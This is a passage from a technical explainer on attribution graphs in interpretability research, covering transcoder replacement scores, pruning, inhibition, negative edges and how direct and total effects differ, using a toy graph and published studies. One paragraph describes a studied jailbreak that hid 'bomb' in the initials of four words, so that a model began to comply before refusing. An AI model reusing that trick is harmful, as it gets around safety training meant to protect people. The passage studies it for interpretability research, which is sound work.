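Cross-layer transcoders also have many more parameters because of their extra decoder vectors. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint report from five organizations, compared them with per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters. Cross-layer transcoders generally did better even with the same number of parameters, though per-layer ones were not dramatically worse.

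A skip connection is a linear map from input to output that bypasses the features. Adding one to per-layer transcoders made their reconstructions of the MLP outputs more accurate, but on GPT-2 it did not generally raise the replacement score. Reconstruction accuracy counts everything the skip connection carries, including errors from earlier layers, while the replacement score counts only the part that comes from earlier features.

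### A better match with a lower score

Despite its name, the replacement score does not always track how well the transcoders can replace the MLPs, as an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues shows. They fine-tuned per-layer transcoders with skip connections for GPT-2 so that the model would give nearly the same predictions with all its MLPs replaced and no error terms added back. They measured the mismatch by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

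| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Unexplained variance in MLP outputs | 0.226 | 0.23 |
| Replacement score | 0.723 | 0.705 |

The output match, measured by KL divergence, improved substantially, but the replacement score fell slightly. KL divergence is computed on a model that runs without error terms. The replacement score is computed on the local replacement model, which includes them, and it depends on how much of the influence in that model starts at error nodes.

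Errors that cancel could produce such a result. Suppose the six-node graph had two more error nodes, with direct effects of +5 and −5 on Y. Their effects would cancel, leaving Y at 8. But the absolute values of the edges into Y would add up to 20 instead of 10, so the replacement score would fall from 0.80 to 0.40. Fine-tuning on the final output rewards transcoders for errors that cancel in this way, even though these errors lower the unsigned score.

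It is unknown whether this happened in GPT-2. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that putting more weight on reconstruction error during fine-tuning might have given a better result, but they did not pursue the method further. A drop of 0.018 for one set of transcoders is small, but it shows that a higher replacement score doesn't guarantee a better match to the model's output, or the reverse. A comparison of transcoders should therefore report both the score and the match.

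### Scoring a pruned graph

If a tool prunes nodes and normalizes what remains, these scores can rise as the explanation gets worse. The pruned graph above, which contains only T, F1, F2 and Y, would have a perfect replacement score because pruning removed the only error node.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by counting pruned nodes as errors. If R stays as an error node and F3 becomes one, walks end at T with a probability of 0.50. The replacement score falls from 0.80 to 0.50 and the completeness score from 0.92 to 0.76. Here is how completeness changes with the pruning threshold on a real prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA":

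| Pruning threshold | Completeness score | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.8 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 27 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.04. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.12, which is about ten times as much per node removed. For this prompt, a threshold of 0.9 would be reasonable for someone willing to read 137 nodes. Ameisen and colleagues report that, across prompts, they can generally cut the number of nodes tenfold while reducing completeness by only 20%.

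Lindsey and colleagues turn a pruned node into an error by adding its output to the error node at the same layer and position before taking absolute values and normalizing. Because of this order, a pruned feature can cancel part of an existing error. Suppose the six-node graph had an error node at F3's layer and position with a direct effect of −3 on Y. The replacement score of the full graph would be 8/13, or 0.62. Pruning F3 would improve the score to 5/7, or 0.71, because its +3 would cancel the −3 and leave no error there.

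The same report compares pruning with another way to get small graphs, training transcoders with fewer active features. Relying on either alone is suboptimal. Lindsey and colleagues recommend training transcoders with 5 to 10 times as many active features as the finished graph should have, then pruning the rest. To end up with 20 features per token, for example, one would start with 100 to 200.

These scores describe the pruned graph, not the much smaller diagrams usually shown in papers. Ameisen and colleagues don't score those diagrams because they often leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as "this is a math problem" on an addition prompt.

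### Edges between groups of features

The diagrams also combine features with similar roles into supernodes. On the acronym prompt, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial "D" matters here, so one box can represent all three. Ameisen and colleagues group features by hand because the automatic clustering methods they tried could not produce all the groupings they needed. They generally want the features in a group to excite one another and to have effects of the same sign on later nodes.

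Each feature in the target group gets a normalized input from the source group, which is the sum of its edges from that group's members. The edge between the groups is a weighted average of these inputs:

$$E_{S \to G} = \frac{\sum_{t \in G} x_t \sum_{s \in S} \hat{A}_{ts}}{\sum_{t \in G} x_t}$$

The weight x is the fraction of a feature's input that comes from outside its own group, so features that get most of their input from other members count for less. Because the formula sums over sources but averages over targets, a larger group tends to have stronger outgoing edges but not stronger incoming ones.

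Suppose F1 and F2 form a group. (They would be a poor choice in practice, since their direct effects on Y have opposite signs.) F1 gets all of its input from T, so its weight is 1. F2 gets a third of its input from R and the rest from F1, so its weight is 1/3. The edges into the group are

$$E_{T \to G} = \frac{1 \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0}{\tfrac{4}{3}} = 0.75, \qquad E_{R \to G} = \frac{1 \times 0 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{\tfrac{4}{3}} = 0.08$$

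The remaining 0.17 is input that the group gets from itself.

These numbers are adequate for a diagram, but path sums over them can have large errors. Of the walks that pass through the group in the original graph, 74% continue to T and 26% to R, so the supernode edge understates R's part by a factor of three. This happens because R's input to F2 is multiplied by 1/3 twice, once as F2's weight and once as R's share of F2's input. The edge scores from pruning, 0.56 for T → F1 and 0.20 for R → F2, give the correct split when each is divided by their sum of 0.76.

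## Negative edges between active features

Influence ignores signs, whether a tool takes absolute values or clamps, so a reader who has used it to find the important part of a graph still has to interpret the signs of the direct effects. A negative edge into an active feature means that the feature would have fired more strongly without that input. In the six-node graph, the edge F1 → F3 is −1. F3 has an activation of 3, which would be 4 without the edge.

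The edge does not mean that F1 switched F3 off. To do that, F1 would need a direct effect of −4 or lower, enough to cancel the +4 from T. If F3 had a JumpReLU threshold of 2, an effect of −2 would be enough.

Transcoder features never have negative activations, so a negative edge from a feature always comes from a negative per-unit weight. That weight's sign can change between prompts if attention contributes to it. Suppose, as before, that the weight of −0.25 from F1 to Y is the sum of +0.5 along the residual stream and −0.75 through attention heads. On a prompt where the heads attend half as strongly, the weight would be 0.5 − 0.375 = +0.125, and F1 would excite Y.

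A feature in an image generator can fire despite inhibition. The model FLUX.1 often draws a red stop sign when asked for a white one. Mazur and colleagues traced a feature that is active on red regions and found positive edges from features on the words "stop sign" and negative edges from features for the requested color. The red feature fires because the positive inputs are larger. On eight prompts with unusual colors, the unmodified model produced the requested color in 36.2% of images. Suppressing the red feature raised this to 56.2%, and also suppressing three of its positive sources raised it to 82.1%. The experiment did not change the negative inputs, so it provides evidence only about the positive ones.

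*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tests negative inputs directly. The experiments steer a model toward a concept and measure how often the model detects the change. Features in earlier layers, called "evidence carriers", inhibit "gate" features in later layers. Removing all the carriers substantially increased a gate's activation, as the reading above predicts. The top 20% of carriers accounted for most of the increase, while removing features with weak attributions left the gate close to its baseline.

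### Counting signs along a path

A path lowers its endpoint if it has an odd number of negative edges and raises it if the number is even, because the path's effect is the product of a positive source activation and the per-unit weights along the path.

To get a path with two negative edges, change the weight from F3 to Y from +1 to −1. The direct effect of F3 on Y is then −3, and Y falls from 8 to 2. F1 now has these effects on Y:

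| Path | Negative edges | Calculation | Effect on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 → Y | 1 | 4 × (−0.25) | −1 |
| F1 → F2 → Y | 0 | 4 × 0.5 × 2 | +4 |
| F1 → F3 → Y | 2 | 4 × (−0.25) × (−1) | +1 |
| All paths | | | +4 |

Setting F1 to zero confirms the total. F2 falls to 1 and F3 rises to 4, so Y becomes 2 − 4 = −2, which is 4 less than before. Along the last path, F1 raises Y by weakening a feature that lowers it, an effect neuroscientists call disinhibition.

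The unsigned influences are the same in both versions of the graph, because the absolute values of the edges haven't changed. F1 has an influence of 0.56 in each, although its total effect has doubled from 2 to 4.

The rule gives the direction of the effect along only one path. The direction of the source's total effect also depends on the sizes of the effects along the other paths. In graphs of neurons, the count has to be of negative per-unit weights instead of negative edges, because a neuron's activation can be negative, which flips the sign of its outgoing edges.

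### Negative edges into logits

A logit has no gate, so a negative edge into it always has its full effect. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model predicts "basketball" with 65% confidence. Ameisen and colleagues found two main paths. The words "plays" and "sport" activate features for saying a sport, which raise the logits of "basketball", "football" and other sports. The name activates basketball features, which raise "basketball" and lower "football". The negative edges into "football" mean that its logit would have been higher without the basketball features.

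A lower logit doesn't always mean a lower probability, because probabilities depend on the differences between logits:

$$p_Y = \frac{e^{Y}}{\sum_v e^{v}}$$

Here v runs over the logits of all the tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose the only candidates are token Y, with a logit of 8, and token Z, with a logit of 6.9, and a feature has direct effects of −1 on Y's logit and −3 on Z's. Without those effects, the logits would be 9 and 9.9, and Y would have a probability of 29%. The feature raises that probability to 75%, even though it lowers Y's logit.

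For small effects, the change in the logarithm of Y's probability is approximately

$$\Delta \log p_Y \approx A_{s \to Y} - \sum_v p_v\, A_{s \to v}$$

Whether a feature raises or lowers the probability of token Y depends on how its effect on Y's logit compares with its average effect on all tokens' logits, weighted by their probabilities. Hanna and Ameisen measure logits against the unweighted vocabulary average, which doesn't determine whether Y's probability rises or falls. In the Michael Jordan graph, the basketball features raise the logit of a token with 65% of the probability and lower the logit of "football", so they almost certainly lower the probability of "football" too.

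Even a feature that makes the predicted token less likely does not necessarily support a rival answer. Using circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) often found late-layer features that typically activate just before a certain token but have strong negative weights to it (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). One suppresses "Austin" in contexts where it is the likely next word. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but are unsure of their exact role.

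The sign also describes an effect on a token, not on a behavior. When the model broke off a harmful answer with "However", one group of refusal features had a negative effect on that word. These features promoted a different way of refusing, one that begins with "I", so their negative effect on "However" does not mean that they opposed the refusal.

### Successful inhibition leaves no edge

Attribution graphs contain only active features. If inhibition switches a feature off, the feature and all of its edges are left out of the graph. The graph therefore shows negative edges between features only where inhibition did not switch the target off.

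Suppose the weight from F1 to F3 gets steadily more negative while everything else into F3 stays the same:

| Weight F1 → F3 | Direct effect | Pre-activation of F3 | Activation of F3 | Edge in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | −1 | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| −0.75 | −3 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| −1.25 | −5 | −1 | 0 | none |

In the last row, the graph omits the strongest inhibition, and this omission can reverse the conclusion about F1. With F3 off (and its weight into Y back at +1), Y is −1 + 6 = 5. The remaining graph has two paths from F1 to Y, with effects of −1 and +4, so F1 appears to raise Y by 3. But setting F1 to zero switches F3 on with an activation of 4. Y is then 2 + 4 = 6, which is 1 more than before, so F1 was lowering the logit, mostly by keeping F3 off.

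The omission also makes inhibition look weaker than it is. If a feature has no bias, it can be active only when its positive inputs outweigh its negative ones. So every such feature in a graph will show more excitation than inhibition, however much inhibition the model uses. Counting positive and negative edges in a graph therefore can't show whether excitation or inhibition is more important in the model as a whole.

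Similarly, only the most likely output tokens get logit nodes, so a token that the model has strongly suppressed usually has none. "Football" was probable enough to appear in the Michael Jordan graph, but a sport that the basketball features had suppressed much more strongly might not have been.

### The "can't answer" features

The best-known example of missing inhibition concerns what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about a person. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continues with "Pickleball", a guess about an unknown name. When a user asks the same thing in a conversation, the model's response is an apology and a statement that it can't find a record of such a sports figure. Lindsey and colleagues looked for the mechanism behind this difference.

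In the first trace, which follows the apology, features related to sports push the model toward naming a sport, but a stronger parallel path leads to the apology through a group of "can't answer" features. Features that fire on almost any conversation between a human and an assistant excite this group directly, which suggests that the group is on by default. "Unknown name" features, which receive input from the name's tokens and from a general feature for first names, excite the group further.

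If the model declines by default, something has to override that default when it knows the answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model about Michael Jordan and traced what influenced the "can't answer" features, rather than what influenced the answer, "Basketball". Each of these features was inactive or less active than on the Batkin prompt. Features for known entities and known answers inhibited them, and features for Michael Jordan excited those inhibitory features.

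A graph that started from "Basketball" would have left out any "can't answer" feature that was inactive. The researchers knew which features to trace only because the Batkin prompt had activated them.

Interventions mostly supported this account. Activating the known-entity and known-answer features on the Batkin prompt made the model name seemingly random sports, including chess. Inhibiting the known-answer features on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt did not make the model refuse. The interventions also had to be quite strong compared with the features' normal activations, so Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

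The same circuit helps explain a real hallucination. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. When asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it said it couldn't name one with confidence. None of the known-answer features were active for Batson, and activating them made the model invent an answer. For Karpathy, several were active, though more weakly than for the Jordan prompt, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues strongly suppressed these known-answer features, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer. The model apparently recognized Karpathy's name but couldn't recall a paper he wrote.

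### Finding the features that stayed off

Tracing an inactive feature is mathematically possible because its pre-activation still splits into direct effects. Mazur and colleagues attribute pre-activations instead of activations partly for this reason. When F3 is off, its incoming edges are +4 from T and −5 from F1, so it would be on without F1.

The feature's outgoing edges are all zero because its activation is zero. It therefore has no influence on the logits, so pruning would remove it even if a tool had added it. The tool would have to exempt it from pruning, or list separately what it would do if it were active.

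Choosing which features to add is harder, since tens of millions are inactive on any prompt. For the "can't answer" case, the researchers compared pairs of prompts about known and unknown names and kept the features that were active on at least one prompt in a pair. Ameisen and colleagues expect this strategy to be important for many analyses. But it requires someone to guess a useful contrast in advance, and one attraction of attribution graphs is that they can reveal mechanisms nobody has guessed.

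*What is Missing?* (2026) develops a related method for image classifiers. An ordinary attribution explains the predicted class on one image, so it can reveal inhibition only by concepts in that image. The method also attributes the same class on images from other classes, or on a diverse set of samples, where a concept that inhibits the class appears with a negative attribution. Tracing the "can't answer" features on the Michael Jordan prompt applies the same principle, but with one carefully chosen prompt instead of a diverse set. Using many prompts would reduce the need to guess a good one, but someone would still have to choose the target.

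Ameisen and colleagues also suggest searching for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active. This would mean switching off each active feature in turn and recording which others become active. In the six-node graph, switching off F1 would reveal F3. The search needs one run for each active feature rather than one for each inactive feature, which makes it far more practical. The library by Hanna and colleagues already supports such runs, since it can set any feature to a chosen value and return the new activations of the others.

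This search would miss features kept off by redundant inhibitors. If two features each had a direct effect of −5 on F3, its pre-activation would be 4 − 10 = −6. Removing either one would raise the pre-activation only to −1, so F3 would stay off. Redundancy may be common, since whole groups of features inhibited "can't answer" on the Jordan prompt. Switching off groups would help, but the number of possible groups grows very quickly with the number of features.

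A feature may also be off because nothing excited it. Lindsey and colleagues studied a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, that hid the word "bomb" in the initials of four other words. The model spelled out the word and began to comply before it refused. Graphs for the few words after "bomb" showed mostly copying and grammar, and did not explain the late refusal. The researchers suspected that the model had not yet combined the word with the request to make one. Activating a "make a bomb" feature on the spelled-out word, at ten times its activation later in the response, could make the model refuse immediately. The delay therefore seems to have come from a lack of excitation rather than from inhibition.

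Tracing the refusal features would help distinguish these explanations, because an inhibited feature has large negative inputs, while a feature that nothing excited has only weak positive inputs.

Removing inhibition may also be insufficient to change the output. In the graph of a cat feature in FLUX.1, Mazur and colleagues found a feature that fires on the word "dog" and has many negative outgoing edges. They hypothesized that it keeps cat features down when the prompt asks for a dog. They tested this on 12 scenes with three random seeds each, multiplying the activations by negative numbers to reverse the features' effects:

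| Intervention on dog prompts | Multiplier | Images with a cat |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressor only | −60 | 0 of 36 |
| Dog features only | −60 | 1 of 36 |
| Dog features and suppressor | −20 and −30 | 13 of 36 |

Reversing the suppressor alone never produced a cat, which Mazur and colleagues expected because other features still represented the dog. Suppressing only those features removed the dog in 29 of the 36 images but almost never replaced it with a cat. Doing both replaced the dog with a cat in over a third of cases, at weaker settings. This is good evidence that the suppressor matters, but the experiment doesn't isolate its contribution because the dog features had a different multiplier in the combined test.

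*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey et al.) still lists how to find important suppressive edges as an open question. In all the successful cases here, a person first chose a contrast, such as a known versus an unknown name or a dog versus a cat.

### Opposite signs inside a group

Combining features into supernodes can also hide inhibition. In the version of the six-node graph where F3 lowers Y, suppose F2 and F3 form a group. Their direct effects on Y are +6 and −3, so the group's signed edge to Y is +3. F1's effects on F2 and F3 are +2 and −1, so its signed edge to the group is +1. A diagram with these sums would show F1 mildly exciting a group that mildly raises Y. In the full graph, F1 excites F2 and inhibits F3, and both changes raise Y.

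Absolute values prevent the cancellation but remove the signs, so the group would appear to have a strong effect of unknown direction. Keeping separate totals for positive and negative effects (+6 and −3 here) avoids both problems.

Mixed groups also make experiments harder to interpret. Setting F2 and F3 to zero together lowers Y by 3, while setting only F2 to zero lowers it by 6 and setting only F3 to zero raises it by 3. If the two effects were equal in size, setting both features to zero would leave Y unchanged, and someone might conclude that neither feature mattered. This is a good reason to group only features with effects of the same sign, as Ameisen and colleagues generally do.

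Merging one feature's activity across token positions carries the same risk. Mazur and colleagues store the feature's activation at each position in their merged nodes. These activations show where the feature fired, but they are never negative, so on their own they can't show which positions had negative effects.

### Why co-activation statistics miss inhibition

Per-unit weights along the residual stream barely depend on the prompt, so they are available even when the target is off and might reveal inhibition that a single graph misses. But they are hard to interpret, because a model's millions of features share one residual stream, and many pairs have large weights by accident even though they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference.

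To filter it out, they multiply each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together. They call the result the target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

$$\text{TWERA}_{s \to t} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; w_{s \to t}$$

where 𝔼 is the average over a large sample of text. If s always switches t off, the two are never active together, so the numerator is zero and TWERA is zero, no matter how negative the weight is.

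Suppose that in a sample of 100 tokens, F3 receives +4 from T on 20 of them and nothing on the rest. F1 is active on 10 of those 20, with an activation of 4, and on no others. If the whole weight from F1 to F3 runs along the residual stream, TWERA changes with it as follows:

| Weight F1 → F3 | F3 when F1 is active | TWERA |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 3 | −0.43 |
| −0.75 | 1 | −0.60 |
| −0.95 | 0.2 | −0.18 |
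| −1.25 | 0 | 0 |

As inhibition strengthens, the score first grows, then shrinks as F3 approaches zero, and reaches zero when the inhibition is complete. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that TWERA handles inhibition poorly.

A comparison of the weights of 1,000 sampled features with co-activation over about 150 million tokens found that large negative weights were much less prominent among pairs that were ever active together. Successful inhibition and interference would both produce this pattern, so these statistics don't distinguish between them. Interference is plausible because many of the largest positive weights also connected features that were never active together, which inhibition can't explain.

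Another filter avoids the problem by restricting the analysis to a narrow domain. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept every feature that was active on at least 10 of 10,000 problems and examined the weights among them. Each feature has to be active somewhere in the domain, but a pair doesn't have to be active together, so the filter can keep both a feature and one it always suppresses. This works for addition because one can list all the problems, but no such list exists for most of what a language model does.

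## When direct and total effects disagree

A node's direct effect on a logit can differ greatly in size from its indirect effect through other features, and the two can have opposite signs. Four versions of this occur in the six-node graph, two of them after a change to one weight:

| Disagreement | Node and graph | Direct | Indirect | Total | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No direct edge | T, original graph | 0 | +6 | +6 | 0.80 |
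| Opposite signs | F1, original graph | −1 | +3 | +2 | 0.56 |
| Cancellation | F1, weight F2 → Y changed from 2 to 1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Offset | F1, weight F1 → Y changed from −0.25 to −1 | −4 | +3 | −1 | 0.66 |

F1 has a similar influence in all three of its rows, although its total effects are +2, 0 and −1. All these numbers come from the graph alone, without any change to the model.

### Effects that run through later features

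In the graph for the acronym "DAG", Ameisen and colleagues found that the features for the word "Analytics" contribute to the logit mostly through three later groups of features, "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG", where an underscore stands for any letter. The "say _A" features in turn act on the logit through "say DA_". The "Analytics" features also have a direct edge to the logit, which runs only through attention heads, but that edge alone omits most of their effect.

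Ameisen and colleagues suppress an "Analytics" feature over a range of layers starting at layer 1, and hold the MLP outputs in that range fixed so that other features there can't pass on a response. As the range grows, the effect on the logit should level off before layer 13, because the three groups are all in layer 13 or later and can still respond. It should then shrink as the range takes in more of them. Once the range covers every layer, only the direct effect is left.

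Attention heads can also have large total effects and small direct ones. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studies how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. One head in layer 24 has a large total effect that is mostly indirect, because it supplies information to later heads, which copy the correct letter to the output.

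A transcoder graph would probably understate this head's role, because the information goes into the later heads' queries, which determine where they attend. The graph freezes attention patterns, so both the direct and total effects omit this route. Ameisen and colleagues encountered this limit with a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II. Their graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that was active on the correct option, but it did not show how the model had identified that option.

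### Opposite signs

F1 raises Y overall despite its negative edge, so anyone who read only the edge would get the direction wrong.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports a similar reversal in a real model. The paper studies entropy neurons, which adjust the model's confidence in its predictions, and induction heads, which help the model continue a repeated sequence. Some entropy neurons become more active when text repeats, and turning off the induction heads makes them less active. The heads therefore raise these neurons' activation overall, but their direct effect on the neurons is often negative. The paper suggests that other components convert the negative signal into a positive one. Likely candidates are an attention head in layer 11 and the MLPs in layers 8 to 10, which have strong direct effects on several of the neurons.

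Statisticians have studied this situation in mediation analysis, where F1 would be a cause, Y an outcome, and F2 and F3 mediators that transmit part of the effect. When the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, they call this inconsistent mediation or suppression. Exercise, for example, burns energy but can also make people eat more, so its total effect on weight may be smaller than its direct effect, or even zero. Many psychologists used to look for mediators only after detecting a total effect. Critics of that rule point out that the total effect can be near zero because two large effects cancel each other.

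A common summary in that field, the indirect effect as a share of the total, is also not a meaningful proportion in these examples. It is 3/2, or 150%, for F1 in the original graph, −300% in the offset example, and undefined in the cancellation example. Reporting the two effects separately is clearer.

### Paths that cancel exactly

Changing F2's weight into Y from 2 to 1 lowers Y to −1 + 3 + 3 = 5. F1's path through F2 now contributes +2, while its direct edge and its path through F3 contribute −1 each, so its total effect is 0. Setting F1 to zero confirms this, since F2 falls to 1, F3 rises to 4, and Y stays at 1 + 4 = 5.

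The normalized inputs to Y are now 1/7 from F1 and 3/7 each from F2 and F3. F1's influence is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{7} + \tfrac{3}{7} \times \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{3}{7} \times 0.2 = 0.51$$

F2 and F3 each have an influence of 0.43, so the feature with the highest influence is the one whose removal would leave the logit unchanged.

F1 can still matter, because a total effect applies to only one target. Suppose a rival token Z gets a logit of 3 from F3. Removing F1 would leave Y's logit at 5 but raise Z's to 4. If these were the only two candidates, the probability of Y would fall from 88% to 73%. The cancellation also holds only while F3 is active. If F1's activation rose above 16, F3 would switch off, and any further increase in F1 would raise Y's logit.

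Estimates of a component's total effect are unreliable when its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if a component took the value it has on another prompt. They compared these estimates with the actual changes in Pythia-12B. Three neurons stood out because the gradients had badly underestimated their importance. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, respectively, while the third had no direct effect. The median ratio was 0.77 among all neurons with a direct effect.

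A high ratio makes the total effect sensitive to small errors. For example, if a neuron has a direct effect of +12.2 and an indirect effect of −11.2, its total effect is +1, and a 9% error in the indirect effect could make the total appear to be zero.

Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, repeats the estimate while blocking gradients through one layer at a time. It then adds the absolute values of the results and divides by one less than the number of layers. Suppose F1, F2 and F3 in the cancellation example are in three separate layers. Blocking F2's layer gives F1 an effect of −2, blocking F3's gives +1, and blocking F1's gives 0. The absolute values sum to 3, and dividing by 2 gives F1 a score of 1.5 instead of 0. Like influence, the score has no sign. GradDrop's advantage shrank when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many pairs of prompts, because the cancellation tended to be specific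 to one pair.

### Strong direct effects that later layers offset

In the offset example, F1 has a direct effect of −4 on Y. Its path through F2 contributes +4 and its path through F3 contributes −1, so its total effect is −1. In a list of the logit's inputs, F1 would look more important than F3, which has a direct effect of +3. But removing F1 would change Y by only 1, while removing F3 would change it by 3.

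Lieberum and colleagues saw something similar in Chinchilla. They ranked attention heads and MLP layers by direct effect and found that 45 of them accounted for 80% of the positive total. They then measured each one's total effect by swapping in its output from a question with a different answer. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. They suspected that later layers weaken logits that are too strong, but did not test this. They also noted that mixing activations from two prompts might have unintended effects.

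The pattern is widespread in a smaller, 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured each layer's direct effect on the logit of the predicted token. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the logit fell. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct effect, although they expected it to be at least as large because the replacement should also disrupt later layers.

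McGrath and colleagues found two reasons why direct and total effects can disagree. First, late MLP layers tend to lower the logit of the predicted token, and they lower it less when an earlier attention layer no longer raises it. An attribution graph can represent this as a negative indirect path. Second, when the researchers disabled one attention layer, a later one sometimes took over its role. A path sum may miss this compensation, which can depend on changes in attention or on features that were inactive on the original prompt.

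### Which number answers which question

Direct effects show which parts of the model a feature affects without acting through anything in between. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which builds its graphs from components of the model's weights, argues that direct effects give the clearest picture of a component's role in the model's algorithm. It isolates direct effects the way transcoder graphs do, by blocking gradients at the components in between.

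The signed total estimates how much the output would lose without a feature, provided the same features stay active. Direct effects on the logit are a poor substitute, even though they add up to the logit exactly. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, ranks neurons and attention channels by their direct contributions and points out that this leaves out what later layers do with an early component's output. Oskin calls a ranking by total path effects the natural next version of the measurement.

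Contributions from different components can also oppose each other. Across the 18 models Oskin studied, the direct contributions against the predicted token were a median of seven times as large as the net contribution. A logit can therefore be a small difference between large sums even if the effects along each component's own paths all have the same sign.

Influence is best for deciding where to look in a large graph. In the cancellation example, F1 ranks first among the features by influence but would rank last by the size of its total effect. This works only because influence takes absolute values before summing over paths. If a tool took them only when ranking nodes, as the glossary of *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes, F1 would score 0 because its paths would already have cancelled.

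These numbers are easy to confuse because one graph can contain several of them. Hanna and colleagues describe feature circuits in general as having total effects for features and direct effects for edges, but their library returns a matrix of direct effects and prunes nodes by unsigned influence. Anyone who wants signed total effects has to calculate them from the matrix and the activations.

### A checking procedure

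Before describing what a node does, one should write down its direct effect on the target, its signed total, its influence and its two or three largest signed paths. For the cancellation example, this gives:

| Node | Direct | Total | Influence | Largest paths to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | +4 | 0.86 | +4 through F3; +2 through F1 and F2 |
| R | 0 | +1 | 0.14 | +1 through F2 |
| F1 | −1 | 0 | 0.51 | +2 through F2; −1 direct; −1 through F3 |
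| F2 | +3 | +3 | 0.43 | +3 direct |
| F3 | +3 | +3 | 0.43 | +3 direct |

T has no direct edge to Y, so only the last column shows how it acts. F1 has a route to the logit, since its influence is 0.51, but its total effect is 0 because its effects cancel. The paths show which ones.

A search backward from the target can find the largest paths without listing them all. For each node, it stores the few paths with the largest per-unit effects in absolute value, along with their signs. The candidates are the node's direct edge to the target and the stored paths of the features it feeds, with each stored path's effect multiplied by the weight of the connecting edge. This finds the right paths because multiplying effects by the same weight doesn't change their ranking by absolute value.

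The largest paths may still give a misleading sum. T's two largest paths add up to +6, but its total is +4, so the paths that the table omits contribute −2. In a real graph, thousands of small paths could outweigh the top three. A ratio that includes every path helps here:

$$\frac{|\text{total effect}|}{\text{sum of the absolute effects of all paths}}$$

The denominator comes from the same backward calculation as the total effect, with every per-unit weight replaced by its absolute value. The ratio is 1 if all of a node's paths have the same sign and 0 if they cancel completely. F1 has a ratio of 2/6 = 0.33 in the original graph, 1/9 = 0.11 in the offset example and 0 in the cancellation example. When the ratio is close to zero, small errors in the paths can reverse the sign of the total, so it is safer to describe the opposing paths than to say the feature raises or lowers the output.

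### Removing nodes without changing the totals

Some disagreements disappear if the graph has different nodes. To remove a feature k without losing its effect, one adds the path through k to the direct weight between each source s and target t:

$$w'_{s \to t} = w_{s \to t} + w_{s \to k}\, w_{k \to t}$$

Removing F2 from the original graph in this way changes F1's weight into Y from −0.25 to −0.25 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.75. Its direct effect changes from −1 to +3. R, which had no direct edge to Y, gets one of +2. The edges into Y still add up to 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. Here are F1's effects for every choice of the other features:

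| Features in the graph | Direct | Indirect | Total | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, F2, F3 | −1 | +3 | +2 | 0.56 |
| F1, F3 | +3 | −1 | +2 | 0.45 |
| F1, F2 | −2 | +4 | +2 | 0.50 |
| F1 | +2 | 0 | +2 | 0.25 |

The total effect is +2 in every row, while the direct effect has a different value in each row and changes sign. Influence also changes, because paths that the tool has combined into one edge can cancel before the tool takes absolute values.

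If pruning deleted F2 without carrying its effect over, F1 would keep only its two negative paths, and its total effect would appear to be −2.

Merging features can also turn indirect effects into direct ones. When a cross-layer transcoder replaces a per-layer one and collapses a chain such as the repeated Copenhagen features, effects that passed along the chain can appear as direct edges. The calculation above guarantees equal totals, but replacing the transcoder doesn't, because the two transcoders are different approximations of the model.

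*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) deliberately leaves intermediate nodes out of its graphs. The graphs show how a reasoning model's computation differs from its base model's, so the only features in them are those that represent the difference. The base model's MLPs are not nodes, and each edge includes the effects that pass through them. A strong edge in such a graph may therefore correspond to many indirect paths in a standard transcoder graph, and the direct effects in the two graphs are not comparable.

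## How well influence predicts the effect of changing a feature

The path sums so far describe the local replacement model, a linear copy that matches the original model on one prompt. Researchers usually want to know what the original model would do if they switched a feature off or turned it up. When we set F1 to zero by hand, Y fell by exactly 2, the total effect of F1, but only because F2 and F3 stayed on and nothing outside the graph changed in response. Neither condition is guaranteed in a real model, so the change in Y may differ from the total effect.

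### What else can change

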